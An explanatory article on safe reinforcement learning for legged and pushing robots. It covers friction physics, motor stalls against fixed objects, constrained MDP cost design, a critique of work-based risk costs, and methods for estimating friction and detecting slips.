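# Safe reinforcement learning for robots that must avoid slips, falls and unmovable objects

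## Physical hazards, friction and the basics of reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how machines can learn by trial and error without doing unacceptable harm, either during or after training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Unlike in a board game, a bad trial can break a robot. A walking robot can fall on a slippery floor, and a robot that pushes against an immovable object can lose its footing or burn out its motors.

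In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied slipping with a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. They trained two policies in a simulator (a policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot observes to what it does) and tested both on a wet vinyl sheet that stood in for ice. The robot slipped and fell in three of ten trials with the policy trained on a single friction value. It never fell in ten trials with the policy trained on a range of friction values, although it still slipped when it walked backwards. On carpet, the two policies performed similarly. These samples are small. If both policies were equally prone to falling, all three falls would happen with the first policy about one time in ten by chance.

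An unmovable object usually does slower damage. In *RedVLA* (2026), a stress test of robot controllers that follow instructions in ordinary language, a robot tried to open the middle drawer of a unit while the open bottom drawer blocked it. The robot stayed almost still and kept up a contact force of more than 100 newtons (N). Pushing like this heats the motors. *Nori A3* (2026), which describes a low-cost two-armed robot, explains how this can ruin cheap servo motors. The controller commands a position beyond the obstacle, and its correction grows for as long as the error persists. The motor then draws its maximum (stall) current, and its windings heat up until it is ruined. For *The Open Ant* (2026), engineers loaded a legged research robot so heavily that its joints could not move, and kept commanding them downward. One knee motor reached its 72 °C cutoff and shut down after about 30 minutes.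 As a crude safeguard, the six-legged robot in *Autonomous Obstacle Legipulation with a Hexapod Robot* (2020) stops a pushing leg and returns it to a safe position when any of the leg's joints overloads.

### Friction and the friction cone

Both hazards come down to how much sideways force a contact can carry. Coulomb's model of dry friction sets the limit:

F_t ≤ μ F_n

Here F_n is the normal force, which presses the two surfaces together, F_t is the tangential force, which acts along the surface, and μ is the friction coefficient, the ratio of the largest possible friction force to the normal force. The coefficient depends on both surfaces and their condition, so a rubber foot has no single coefficient. The value is about 1.0 for rubber on dry concrete, about 0.3 for rubber on wet concrete, and about 0.03 for steel on ice.

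Most pairs of surfaces have two coefficients of friction. The static coefficient applies while the surfaces rest against each other, and the kinetic coefficient, which is usually smaller, applies once they slide. A foot therefore loses some of its grip when it starts to slide, and a box takes more force to start moving than to keep moving.

Engineers often draw the inequality as a friction cone. In the Modern Robotics textbook chapter *Grasping and Manipulation*, this cone is the set of all forces that a contact with friction can transmit. Its axis points straight out of the surface, and the tangent of its half-angle is μ. The surfaces stick when the contact force lies inside the cone, and when they slide, the force lies on the cone's boundary. *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments* (2026) notes that Coulomb's law alone does not determine the friction force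 while the contact sticks, which complicates computing it. The force can take any value inside the cone, depending on the other forces on the body.

Simulators tend to simplify friction. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Model Matching in COBRA, a Slithering Snake Robot* (2024) describes two approximations in ODE, a widely used physics engine. One replaces the round friction cone with a pyramid, which is quicker to compute. The other treats μ as a fixed maximum sideways force, independent of the normal force, so a heavy robot has no more grip than a light one. A policy that learned about pushing in a simulator with this second approximation would have learned the wrong relationship between weight and grip.

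The friction cone limits how far a leg can tilt during walking before the foot slips. If the leg is light compared with the body, the force on the ground runs roughly along the leg, so the ratio of tangential to normal force is roughly the tangent of the leg's tilt from vertical. The foot therefore holds up to a tilt of 45 degrees at a friction coefficient of 1.0, about 11 degrees at 0.2 and about 7 degrees at 0.12. Long strides need large tilts, which is why people shuffle on ice.

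A shuffle is not the best gait everywhere, though. *When to Waddle* (Gu, Oke and colleagues, 2026) notes that a slipping foot breaks the no-slip assumption in many models of walking, and reports tests of a 54 cm two-legged robot on a plastic sheet with a friction coefficient of 0.12 and a rubber floor with a coefficient of 0.45. The robot used a penguin-like gait that swings the torso over the standing leg. On the plastic, it walked faster with a high centre of mass (0.261 metres per second) than with a low one (0.199). On the rubber, it was much slower with the high centre of mass (0.043 against 0.108). The movements were tuned by hand, so the result is about mechanics and does not yet tell us about learning. It does mean that a robot needs some information about the floor before it can choose how to move well.

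### Why the robot slides and the box stays

Pushing involves two contacts with the floor. The robot presses the box forward, the box presses the robot back with equal force, and the same inequality holds under the robot's feet and under the box. Take a 50 kg robot whose feet have a coefficient of 0.2 with the floor, and a 50 kg box whose base has a coefficient of 0.4. With gravity at 9.81 metres per second squared:

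- largest horizontal push before the robot's feet slide: 0.2 × 50 × 9.81 ≈ 98 N
- push needed to start the box: 0.4 × 50 × 9.81 ≈ 196 N

The robot slides backwards and the box stays where it is. Stronger motors would not help, because the feet slip at half the force needed to move the box. *Legged Robots for Object Manipulation* (2023), a review, states that a push on flat ground must generally exceed the friction coefficient times the object's weight. It also notes that pushing robots tend to be heavy, wide-based and powerful. Weight helps because it raises the normal force under the robot's feet.

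Better grip protects a robot from slipping but can expose its motors to overheating. If the robot's coefficient of friction rises to 0.8, its feet hold up to about 392 N, and it can move the box. But if the box is fixed to the wall and the motors can deliver only 250 N, nothing slides and the motors stall at full effort, which starts the overheating chain. The robot also can't learn much about an object from the fact that it stays still. *Context-aware collaborative pushing of heavy objects using skeleton-based intention prediction* (2025) explains that friction on an object at rest balances whatever force acts on it, up to the static limit. The 50 kg box therefore stays still whether the robot pushes it with 60 N or 190 N.

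The calculation assumes a level floor, rigid bodies, a purely horizontal push and known friction coefficients. If the robot also lifts the box while pushing, the box can move before the robot's feet slip, because lifting shifts some of the box's weight onto the feet. In the example, an upward pull of about 164 N makes the two friction limits equal, at about 131 N, and with slightly more lift the box moves first. The robot would need a handle or an edge to pull on. *Mobile Pedipulation for Object Sliding via Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes a wheeled two-legged robot that uses a related method. It accelerates, then brakes hard to produce a large forward force, and lowers the vertical force during braking to reduce the friction under the object. With a friction coefficient of 0.3 between object and floor and 0.9 at the wheels, it can start objects of up to 23 kg moving, which is more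 than its own mass.

The box may also tip over. A box of depth b, pushed at height h, tips before it slides if h is greater than b/(2μ), where μ is the coefficient of friction between the box and the floor. A box half a metre deep with a coefficient of 0.4 tips if pushed above about 63 cm. In *Optimization-based Posture Generation for Whole-body Contact Motion by Contact Point Search* (2025), the humanoid HRP-2 pushed a 20 kg shelf on a high-friction floor. The shelf toppled when pushed with the hands, so the robot pushed lower down with its knees.

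*Inverse Dynamics with Rigid Contact and Friction* (2015) lists viscous friction and the Stribeck effect (a change in friction with sliding speed) among the effects that Coulomb's model omits. Both matter most where a liquid film separates the surfaces, so the model's simple inequality is least reliable on wet floors.

### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the robot takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. For example, Naik and colleagues' robot observes 45 numbers, including joint angles, joint speeds, the direction of gravity and the joystick command. Its action is a target angle for each of 12 joints. Its reward increases when it follows the joystick command and decreases when it slips, falls or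 uses high motor torque.

Those 45 numbers do not include friction. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats this as normal for robots, which may observe how an object looks and moves without knowing its mass or friction coefficient. These hidden parameters make the task a partially observable MDP. A good policy then has to use past observations and actions, because how the robot moved after its last push is evidence about the floor's friction.

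The aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ, a little below 1, for each step of delay. A value function V estimates this total from a given state onward, and the Bellman equation ties the value of one state to the value of the next:

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

In the Bellman equation, the value of a state is the reward for the current step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. If a fall carries a large negative reward, a learner using this equation assigns low values to the states just before the fall, then to the states before those. The discount factor γ determines how far back this effect extends. A fall 50 steps ahead keeps about 61% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and about 0.5% at γ = 0.9.

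Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are two common training algorithms in robotics. PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Naik and colleagues call it the de facto approach for moving policies from simulation to real robots. SAC learns from both stored and new experience, and adds a reward for varied actions so that the robot keeps exploring.

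### From a penalty to a limit

The obvious way to make a robot careful is to subtract a penalty for each fall, as the Go2's reward does, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. In an invented example, a fast gait on a dry floor earns 100 points per episode and ends in a fall 10% of the time, a slow gait earns 80 and ends in a fall 1% of the time, and standing still earns nothing and never ends in a fall. The fast gait scores best if the penalty is below about 222 points per fall, the slow gait if it is between about 222 and 8,000, and standing still if it is above 8,000. A designer who wants falls in at most 1% of episodes might therefore choose a penalty of 1,000.

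Suppose the floor is now wet, and the robot falls 5% of the time with the slow gait and 40% with the fast one. With a penalty of 1,000, the slow gait still scores best, at 30 points, but the robot now falls five times as often as the designer wanted. The penalty fixes how many points the robot loses per fall, but how often it falls with the highest-scoring gait depends on the floor.

Real robots show signs of the same problem. Naik and colleagues trained another policy on slopes, and in some trials across the side of an incline, the robot stopped halfway and stood there. They suggest that it may have learned in simulation to avoid the penalty for falling. This is conjecture, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) likewise found in experiments that learning to recover from falls from scratch was "highly sensitive to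 reward design".

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) takes harm out of the reward and gives it a separate number, the cost, with a limit of its own:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] over policies, subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the limit on expected total cost. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit. Replacing r with c in the Bellman equation gives a value function that estimates future harm. Somebody still has to choose d, but an engineer can justify a limit of "at most one fall in a hundred episodes" more easily than a penalty of "1,000 points per fall". Finding a policy that meets the limit is a separate problem with its own algorithms.

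The limit applies to an average, which suits some harms better than others. A total is the natural measure for harms that accumulate, such as slip distance, motor heat and wear. *RedVLA* classifies the blocked drawer as cumulative damage, along with a robot that kept hitting the table while it tried to grasp a packet of cream cheese. But averaging these totals can hide a bad episode. For example, a robot that slides 0.1 m in each of nine episodes and 4 m in the tenth averages 0.49 m, which is within a limit of 0.5 m.

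A fall ends the episode, so it can happen only once per episode. If a fall has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and there is no discounting, the expected total cost is the probability of a fall. With discounting at γ = 0.99, a fall at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the total, so it barely counts toward the limit. Combining slips and falls in one total causes a worse problem. A robot that falls in the first second accumulates little slip cost because the episode is over, so falls need their own cost and limit.

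### When the limit has to hold

The CMDP formulation constrains the final policy but not the policies the robot tries during training, so it does not specify when the robot must start acting safely.

Safety may be required during training itself. Naik and colleagues could ignore that requirement because their walking policies learned in simulation, where a fall breaks nothing. Training took about 11 minutes and used 250 million steps across 8,192 parallel simulated robots. A robot that learns from scratch on real hardware cannot ignore it. Safety may instead be required only in use, when learning has stopped and what matters is how often a fixed policy fails. The trials on wet vinyl tested this kind of safety, with policies that went to the real robot without further training there (zero-shot transfer).

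Adaptation comes between the two, when a robot continues learning on a new floor or task. An update that improves performance on the new task may undo cautious behavior learned on the old one. Naik and colleagues leave continued learning in the real world to future work. In 2022, Song and colleagues proposed, also as future work, that a robot learn in a source task where failure does little harm, then transfer the policy, value function or stored experience to a target task where failure does serious harm. Adaptation is the stage that matters most for this transfer. A low fall rate in the source task does not show that the transfer is safe, and neither does a low fall rate after adaptation, since the robot may have fallen many times while adapting.

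## Turning physical risk into a cost signal

A CMDP needs a number for harm at every step, and an engineer has to choose what it measures. *Learning to Rearrange with Physics-Inspired Risk Awareness* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the physical work that a robot does on the objects it pushes. The workshop slides for the paper give walking on slippery ground and pushing a heavy box as examples of physical risk. The proposed transfer from small pushing, lifting and locomotion trials to later tasks depends on the signal being high when the robot is in danger, but physical work is not high when the danger comes from a slippery floor or an unmovable object.

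### Physical work and its running scale

Work is force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force. To slide a box at a steady speed across a level floor, a robot has to match the friction under the box, so the work is

W = μ m g d

where μ is the friction coefficient between box and floor, m is the mass of the box, g is gravity and d is the distance. A 10 kg box takes about 20 joules (J) per metre on a floor with a coefficient of 0.2, and about 78 J per metre on a floor with a coefficient of 0.8. A 50 kg box takes five times as much on either floor. Song and colleagues add a second term for the work of rotating the box.

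They don't use the joules directly. The program keeps the smallest and largest work values it has met so far, E_min and E_max, and places the work of each new step, E(t), on a scale between them:

c(t) = (E(t) − E_min(t)) / (E_max(t) − E_min(t))

The cost c(t) therefore runs from 0 for the lowest-cost step so far to 1 for the highest-cost step. The designer doesn't need to know in advance how heavy the objects are, because the scale adjusts as the robot explores. *Physics-Aware Robot Learning* (Song, 2021), a thesis proposal describing an earlier version of the same work, sets c(t) to 1 while the two bounds are equal.

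The drawback is that the same push can have different costs at different times. Suppose each step moves the 10 kg box by 5 cm, which takes about 1 J on the slippery floor and 4 J on the rough one. If the robot has met only these two values, the costs are 0 and 1. If it then takes a step that requires no work and pushes a 50 kg box across the rough floor at about 20 J per step, the costs of the two original pushes change to 0.05 and 0.2.

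Song acknowledges that this makes the reward non-stationary, so it changes during learning. PPO can tolerate some of this because it learns from fresh experience. The problem is more serious for transfer, because stored experience that contains only old values of c(t) mixes several scales. A value function trained on these values predicts a total that doesn't correspond to a fixed number of joules, and a CMDP limit on that total would permit different amounts of work in different tasks. Storing the raw work and rescaling it later would be better for reusing the data.

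### Two pushing tasks

Song and colleagues tested the idea in the PyBullet physics simulator, using a model of Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. The torso and arm stayed fixed, and the robot moved boxes by driving into them. At each step it could drive forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The policy received the positions and orientations of the robot and the boxes, but no camera images or direct measurements of mass or friction.

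In the variable friction task, the floor has two bands with friction coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8, and the robot has to push a box to a target area on the other band without hitting obstacles. The shortest path doesn't always require the least work. In an invented layout, a 10 kg box starts on the slippery band, 1 m from the border, and the target lies 1 m beyond the border and 4 m further along. Pushing the box straight to the target covers about 4.5 m and takes about 219 J. If the robot stays on the slippery band until it is level with the target and then crosses, the path is about 5.1 m but takes only about 159 J.

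The ordinary reward for this task penalises every step equally, so the best policy is the fastest one. In the physics-aware version, Song and colleagues replace the fixed penalty with c(t) whenever the robot is pushing. Each step it drives without pushing still scores −1, so the robot can't avoid a penalty by staying away from the box. Reaching the target earns a separate reward.

In the variable mass task, the robot starts at the centre of a circle, with two boxes of identical shape at equal distances from it. One box weighs 10 kg and the other 50 kg, and the robot has to push at least one of them out of the circle. The ordinary reward is the same for either box. The physics-aware reward depends on the work done over the whole episode, scaled against all successful episodes so far, so the reward for success is higher when the robot does less work.

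Song and colleagues used PPO to train policies on both tasks, with and without the physical cost. In the friction task, the policy trained without the cost tended to take the shortest path, while the one trained with it spent more of its path on the slippery band. In the mass task, Song's 2021 proposal reports that the policy trained with the cost always pushed the lighter box across the ten configurations, while the one trained without it pushed the two boxes almost equally often.

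Song and colleagues also ran two ablations, which change one part of a method to see whether it matters. One replaced the work done on the box with the energy used by the robot, and the other replaced the running bounds with fixed ones. They report that the full method performed better than both, but they present the results mainly as training curves, which makes the size of the advantage hard to judge. They ran no trials on a physical robot.

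The experiments show that the reward can steer a policy towards less work, but it is less clear that the policy learned about mass and friction in a form that would transfer. The current positions of two otherwise identical boxes don't reveal which is heavier. In the mass task, the robot could face four directions, and a configuration fixed whether the light box stood on its left or right for each one. Each training run used one configuration, so a policy could succeed by memorising the light box's side for each direction. Song used ten of the sixteen possible configurations to guard against a link between position and mass. This reduces the risk that a lucky layout explains the results across runs, but a policy could still memorise the layout within a run. Such a policy could not recognise a heavy box in a new room.

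### The transfer remains a proposal

In 2021, Song planned a transfer experiment in which a robot would train with a mass of 10 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.8, then face either a coefficient of 0.1 or a mass of 150 kg. Song suggested that the robot might reuse past trajectories, policies, value functions and models of how the world changes. One method was to give the policy the friction and mass as extra inputs. Another was to learn a mapping between the old and new physics so that the old policy could work without further training. Song also warned that simple fine-tuning (continuing to train the old policy on the new task) tends to fail because a trained policy is too specialised and explores too little. The proposal contains no results for these plans.

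The abstract of Song's later dissertation, *Towards Unsupervised Goal Discovery* (2024), includes the physics-inspired reward but doesn't mention transfer to safety tasks. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies zero-shot transfer, but aims to improve performance on unseen tasks rather than to avoid damage. Its policy receives a short numerical description of the task and a learned input shared by all the training tasks.

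A 2025 workshop paper on Song's publication list comes closer to one part of the proposal. It found that in visual navigation, policies trained with PPO generalised better than policies that imitated successful examples, because PPO could combine pieces of past experience, including failures. This gives some reason to think that experience of failure is worth keeping, although the failures were in navigation and did not involve falls. As of mid-2025, the list contained no paper carrying out the safety transfer. No other group appears to have tested it in the form Song and colleagues proposed, but this is hard to confirm because the proposal was only one line of future work in a workshop paper.

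### Low work can mean high danger

Song and colleagues did not test their cost on a robot that could fall or on an unmovable object, so what follows is an inference from their formulas.

A robot does no work on an object that doesn't move, however hard it pushes. In the friction task, a step spent pushing such an object therefore has the lowest possible cost. Once the robot has moved any box, c(t) is 0 for a step spent pushing a fixed one and 1 for a step spent driving without pushing. Over 100 steps without discounting, driving away and looking around incurs a penalty 100 points larger than leaning on the fixed box. If the room also contains a movable box, the reward for reaching the target may still lead the robot away from the fixed one. If the fixed box is the only one, the robot scores highest by continuing to push it, which overheats the motors.

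The starting rule makes an exception when no push has ever moved anything. Both bounds are then zero and c(t) stays at 1, so pushing the fixed box has the same cost as driving. That cost drops to zero as soon as the robot moves something else. A robot that keeps its bounds from a source task with movable boxes would therefore assign zero cost to pushing an unmovable object, starting with the first push. In the mass task, the scaling uses only successful episodes, so an episode spent pushing a fixed box adds nothing to the record of physical cost.

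The cost is low on slippery floors because μ multiplies everything else in the formula. Pushing a 10 kg box takes about 3 J per metre at a coefficient of 0.03, the value for steel on ice, and 78 J at 0.8. In Song's planned transfer test, the floor with a coefficient of 0.1 would have one-eighth the cost of the training floor. The friction task also rewards the robot for staying on the slippery band. This makes sense for a wheeled robot that is unlikely to topple, but a legged robot that learned the same preference would choose the floor where it is most likely to fall. A fall while it was walking without pushing anything would add nothing to the work total, because the robot would be doing no work on any object.

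The measure is still useful because moving heavy objects over rough floors consumes energy and wears out parts, and physical work tracks both. With a small change, it could also account for pushing against fixed objects: the program would multiply the contact force by the distance the robot was commanded to move, instead of the distance the box moved. A robot that pushed a fixed box with 250 N while commanded to move forward 5 cm per step would then incur 12.5 J per step. This "attempted work" would still be low on ice, because sliding feet or wheels can't push hard.

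### Other signals in the same situations

Three cases of the earlier example, a 50 kg robot whose motors can push with at most 250 N, show how other signals compare. In the "feet slide" case, the robot's feet have a friction coefficient of 0.2 with the floor and slide at 0.5 metres per second while the box stays put. In the "fixed box" case, its feet have a coefficient of 0.8 and it pushes at full effort against a box fixed to the wall. In the "heavy box moves" case, which is hard but safe, it has the same grip and pushes a 50 kg box, whose coefficient with the floor is 0.4, at 0.5 metres per second.

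| Signal | Feet slide | Fixed box | Heavy box moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the box, per second | 0 J | 0 J | 98 J |
| Force on the box | 98 N | 250 N | 196 N |
| Motor heating, relative to full effort | 15% | 100% | 62% |
| Foot slip speed | 0.5 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Force left before the feet slip | 0 N | 142 N | 196 N |
| Mechanical power of the robot | 49 W | 0 W | 98 W |
| Fall label | 0 until it falls | 0 | 0 |

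The figures are rough. They are based on the assumption that heating rises with the square of the motors' force, use one friction coefficient for both resting and sliding, and leave out the power needed to move the legs themselves. Even so, work on the box is zero in both dangerous cases and high in the safe one.

**Contact force and joint torque.** A force limit penalises pushing against the fixed box, but it also penalises useful effort. A limit of 150 N would stop the robot from moving the heavy box, which needs 196 N, and would never be reached on the slippery floor, where the feet slip at 98 N. The right limit also depends on the robot. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises foot forces above 50 N on BRUCE, a small humanoid. BRUCE weighs 4.8 kg, so standing on one foot produces about 47 N, and the penalty mostly discourages hard landings. A 50 kg robot would exceed the same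 limit just by standing.

Joint torque is closer to the cause of motor damage. The current in an electric motor is roughly proportional to its torque, and the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. A cost based on squared torque therefore keeps adding up while the robot pushes a fixed box. The total matters more than the value at any one step, because heat can take a long time to build up. The stalled knee of the Open Ant took about half an hour to reach its temperature cutoff. A limit on torque at each step could allow the knee to stall for that whole time, and if the limit were on the total over a short episode, the total could reset long before the motor cooled. Neither force nor torque is a reliable warning of slipping, since a foot that loses its grip can carry less sideways load.

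**Foot slip speed.** The speed of a foot while it touches the ground is a direct measure of slipping. Naik and colleagues' four-legged robot lost reward for slipping, and Huang and colleagues penalise the square root of each foot's speed during contact. Because of the square root, a foot sliding at 1 metre per second incurs only ten times the penalty of one sliding at 1 centimetre per second, although it moves a hundred times as fast. This relatively heavy penalty on small slips encourages clean footsteps, but it reflects danger poorly if small slips are harmless and fast ones cause falls. The signal also appears only once a foot is slipping, and it stays at zero when a robot with good grip pushes a fixed box.

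**Margin to the friction cone.** The friction inequality gives an earlier warning. The margin is the sideways force a foot could still carry before it slips:

margin = μ F_n − F_t

A designer could set the cost to zero while the margin is large and raise it as the margin approaches zero. The robot would then incur a cost before it slipped, giving it a chance to shorten its steps or push less hard.

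The margin depends on μ, which is a hidden parameter. Suppose the robot assumes a coefficient of 0.4 when the real value is 0.2, and tries to push with 150 N. It calculates a margin of about 46 N, but the feet can hold only 98 N, so they slide. Overestimating friction therefore makes this cost fail when the robot is about to slip. The margin also doesn't show whether an object can move. In the table, it is smaller for the fixed box than for the moving one only because the robot pushes harder, and 142 N is still a large reserve.

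Measuring the robot's own energy instead of the work done on the box can solve the problem of the fixed box, depending on which energy the designer measures. Huang and colleagues multiply each joint's torque by its speed and add up the absolute values. A stalled joint has zero speed, so its cost is zero even at maximum torque. They chose this measure because losses to friction and heat are hard to quantify, but heat is what ruins a stalled motor. Electrical power drawn from the battery would include that heat and register the stall.

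Saving energy can also work against balance, so low energy use and safety are separate aims. When Huang and colleagues trained ordinary PPO policies with an energy penalty in the reward, weak penalties failed to reduce consumption, and strong ones caused instability and frequent falls. They instead put a limit on energy use, as in a CMDP.

**Yes/no labels.** A fall label (1 for a fall, 0 otherwise) is easy to define, and it records the harm itself rather than a physical quantity that may not lead to harm. But it contains very little information. A robot that stumbles and recovers in every episode gets the same label as one that walks steadily, and positive examples are scarce if the robot rarely falls, for example once per hundred episodes. A fall label also misses other kinds of harm, such as a robot burning out its motors by pushing against a wall. Methods that learn from such labels usually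 train a safety critic to predict them.

Contact labels have a similar weakness. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Objects Manipulation in Safety-Critical Coordinated Tasks*, Khan, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up objects near an obstacle. Each step in which the arm touched the obstacle cost 1, whatever the force. They set a cost limit of 25 for episodes of up to 500 steps, so the arm could spend 25 steps either brushing the obstacle or pressing hard against it. This label suits a task in which the arm should never touch the obstacle, but not a pushing robot, which has to touch objects to move them.

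### Separate costs for separate harms

No single signal in the table reliably distinguishes both dangerous cases from the safe one, and adding the signals together would not solve this. With Huang and colleagues' reward weights, for example, a foot sliding at 1 metre per second receives the same penalty as a foot force 5 N above the limit. A policy could therefore offset more slipping with slightly softer landings, and the total would not show the change.

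A robot that faces both hazards could instead have separate costs for slipping, motor heating and falls, each with its own limit. The slip cost could combine slip speed with the friction-cone margin, so that it rises before a slip and continues during one. For fixed objects, the heating cost could be paired with a count of time steps in which the robot pushes hard and nothing moves, because motors take time to heat to a dangerous level and also run hot during useful work. These combinations follow from the mechanics but would need testing on robots before anyone relied on them. They also assume that the robot can measure the quantities each cost depends on. A simulator provides exact values for slip speed and friction, but a real robot has to estimate both from its sensors.

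## Sensing slippery ground

Friction is harder for a robot to estimate than slip speed, because a foot that keeps its grip gives almost no information about how close it is to slipping.

### Why friction stays hidden

Suppose a robot's foot presses down with 100 N and pushes sideways with 15 N. It would slip above 20 N of sideways force on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.2, and above 100 N on a floor with a coefficient of 1.0. At 15 N, the foot stays still on both floors and the robot's sensors give the same readings, so the robot can infer only that the coefficient is at least 0.15. If a longer stride raises the sideways force to 25 N, the foot slides on the slippery floor, and the ratio of friction to downward force during the slide gives the kinetic coefficient. A robot that walks gently enough could cross the slippery floor without getting any evidence that it is slippery.

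Soft contacts are a partial exception, because part of the contact patch can slip before the rest. *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) notes that robot hands often use touch sensors to detect this early slip and adjust their grip.

The same problem appears in the mathematics of estimating friction. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain*, look for the coefficient that best explains the robot's last half second of motion:

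minimise over μ: Σ ‖ f(xᵢ, τᵢ, μ) − xᵢ₊₁ ‖²

Here xᵢ is the robot's measured state at step i, τᵢ is the set of motor torques, and f is a physics model that predicts the next state. The program improves its guess of μ by calculating how a small change in μ would affect the prediction. If the guess is far too high, the foot in the model sticks and a small change in μ makes no difference to the prediction, so the guess stays the same even while the real foot slides.

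Kim and colleagues solve this by softening the friction rule. The exact rule is v(μ²F_n² − F_t²) = 0, where v is the slip speed and μ is the friction coefficient, so either the foot is still or the friction force is at its limit. When calculating the effect of a change in μ, they set the product to a small positive number instead of zero, so μ always has some effect. They tested this on HOUND, a four-legged robot that walked between a floor with a coefficient of 1.0 and powdered acrylic boards with a coefficient of 0.19. With the softened rule, the program found the low friction from starting guesses between 0.05 and 1.0. With the exact rule, it often failed when the starting guess was much too high.

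The method still needs a slip to estimate friction. After half a second without an informative slip, the program resets its estimate to 0.8, the value it assumes for ordinary floors. The robot therefore returns to the powdered boards with an estimate about four times too high. HOUND walked with a model-based controller, which calculates forces from equations of motion. Kim and colleagues suggest that such controllers could use the friction estimate, but they tested how good the estimate was, not whether it affected falls.

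A robot could also cause a small slip on purpose to estimate friction. In *Contact Surface Estimation via Haptic Perception* (2020), a robot moves one foot along a surface, starting with a high friction estimate and lowering it whenever the foot slips. This is safer than slipping mid-stride if the other feet carry the weight, but it would slow the robot down.

### Detecting slip at the foot

Many legged robots detect slips without a special sensor. They calculate each foot's speed from the joint angles and the body's motion, and report a slip when a foot that should be still moves faster than a set threshold. The calculated speed is noisy even on good ground, so a threshold low enough to catch small slips also causes false alarms.

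Liu, Cheah and Chuah (2026) moved the measurement to the foot itself in *SlipSense*. They fitted a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, with 65-gram rubber footpads, each containing eight pressure sensors and a motion sensor. One neural network converts the pressure readings into forces in three directions. A second detects slips from the foot's acceleration and rotation and from how quickly the sideways forces change, because these forces fluctuate sharply when a foot starts to slip.

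Slip data is dangerous to collect and hard to label, so the second network learned only from stable steps on floors with good grip. It compresses each 50-millisecond window of data and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs ordinary steps well and unfamiliar ones poorly, so a large error counts as a slip. The alarm threshold is the error that only 0.5% of windows from stable walking exceed. *Proprioceptive Image* (2025) gives some support for training on stable ground alone. Its network learned to detect which feet were touching the ground at a simulated friction coefficient of 1.0, and it still outperformed its baseline at 0.2.

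To test SlipSense, Liu and colleagues tracked the foot with motion-capture cameras and labelled a step as a slip if the foot moved more than about 15 mm after touching down. This is more accurate than counting every step on a slippery patch as a slip, since a foot can land there without slipping.

The Go1 trotted at up to 0.3 metres per second between a laboratory floor with a friction coefficient of about 0.8 and a lubricated vinyl sheet with one of about 0.1. Over more than 200 steps of the front left foot, SlipSense classified 85.9% correctly, compared with 69.3% for a detector based on calculated foot speed. The motion sensor alone reached 83.9%, so most of the gain came from measuring motion at the foot. The force data mainly helped with small slips. The 30 smallest slips that each detector caught averaged 24 mm for the full system, 37 mm for the motion sensor alone and 81 mm for the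 speed-based detector. These are best-case figures. Most of SlipSense's errors occurred near the 15 mm boundary.

Liu and colleagues argue that detecting a 24 mm slip leaves ample time to recover. However, 24 mm is the size of the slip, and the foot may have moved a different distance by the time the alarm came. They report that calculating the forces takes 0.24 milliseconds, but not the delay between the start of a slip and the alarm. A foot sliding at 0.5 metres per second moves 25 mm during one 50-millisecond window.

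SlipSense is a learned detector that is not yet connected to a controller. The robot kept the same trotting gait whether or not SlipSense detected a slip, so the experiment can't show whether the warning comes early enough to prevent a fall. Even a perfect detector of this kind would report a slip only after it had begun. This is a serious limit in a trot, where only two feet support the robot for much of the time.

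### Predicting friction from camera images

A robot can use a camera to detect slippery ground before stepping on it. Materials reflect different mixtures of wavelengths, so a spectral sensor can distinguish surfaces that look alike, but such sensors are expensive. In *Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation*, Prajapati, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) instead use a network, RS-Net, to predict the spectrum from an ordinary colour image. A program divides the image into regions and cuts a square patch from each. RS-Net predicts 1,550 spectral values for each patch, and a smaller network converts them into a friction coefficient. The process runs about five times per second.

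RS-Net learned to predict friction from images of asphalt, brick, grass, ice, sand and tile. The friction values in its training data came from a separate study, not from measurements of the photographed patches.

The estimate feeds a model-based controller that plans foot forces over the next half second. The controller keeps every planned force within the friction cone, using the lowest friction coefficient estimated for any patch in view. If a foot carries 60 N and the controller uses a coefficient of 0.5, it can plan a sideways force of up to 30 N. On ice with a coefficient of 0.05, the foot would slip at 3 N. Lowering the controller's coefficient to 0.05 makes the robot push off more gently.

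The right friction limit can also make a robot faster. In *On Terrain-Aware Locomotion for Legged Robots* (2022), a simulated robot with a model-based controller crawled at 0.11 metres per second on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4. The controller assumed a coefficient of 1.0, and the robot's feet slipped. When the researchers gradually corrected the assumed value, the slipping stopped and the robot could speed up to 0.16 metres per second.

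Prajapati and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials on the six training materials. The robot stayed upright in 79% of trials when the controller assumed a friction coefficient of 0.5 everywhere, and in all of them when it used RS-Net's estimates. In a separate trial on simulated ice, the robot with the fixed coefficient fell within 3 seconds, while the one with RS-Net stayed up. They also tested a real Unitree Go1 on a track that crossed a whiteboard coated in cooking oil. It slipped and failed with a fixed coefficient, but crossed with RS-Net.

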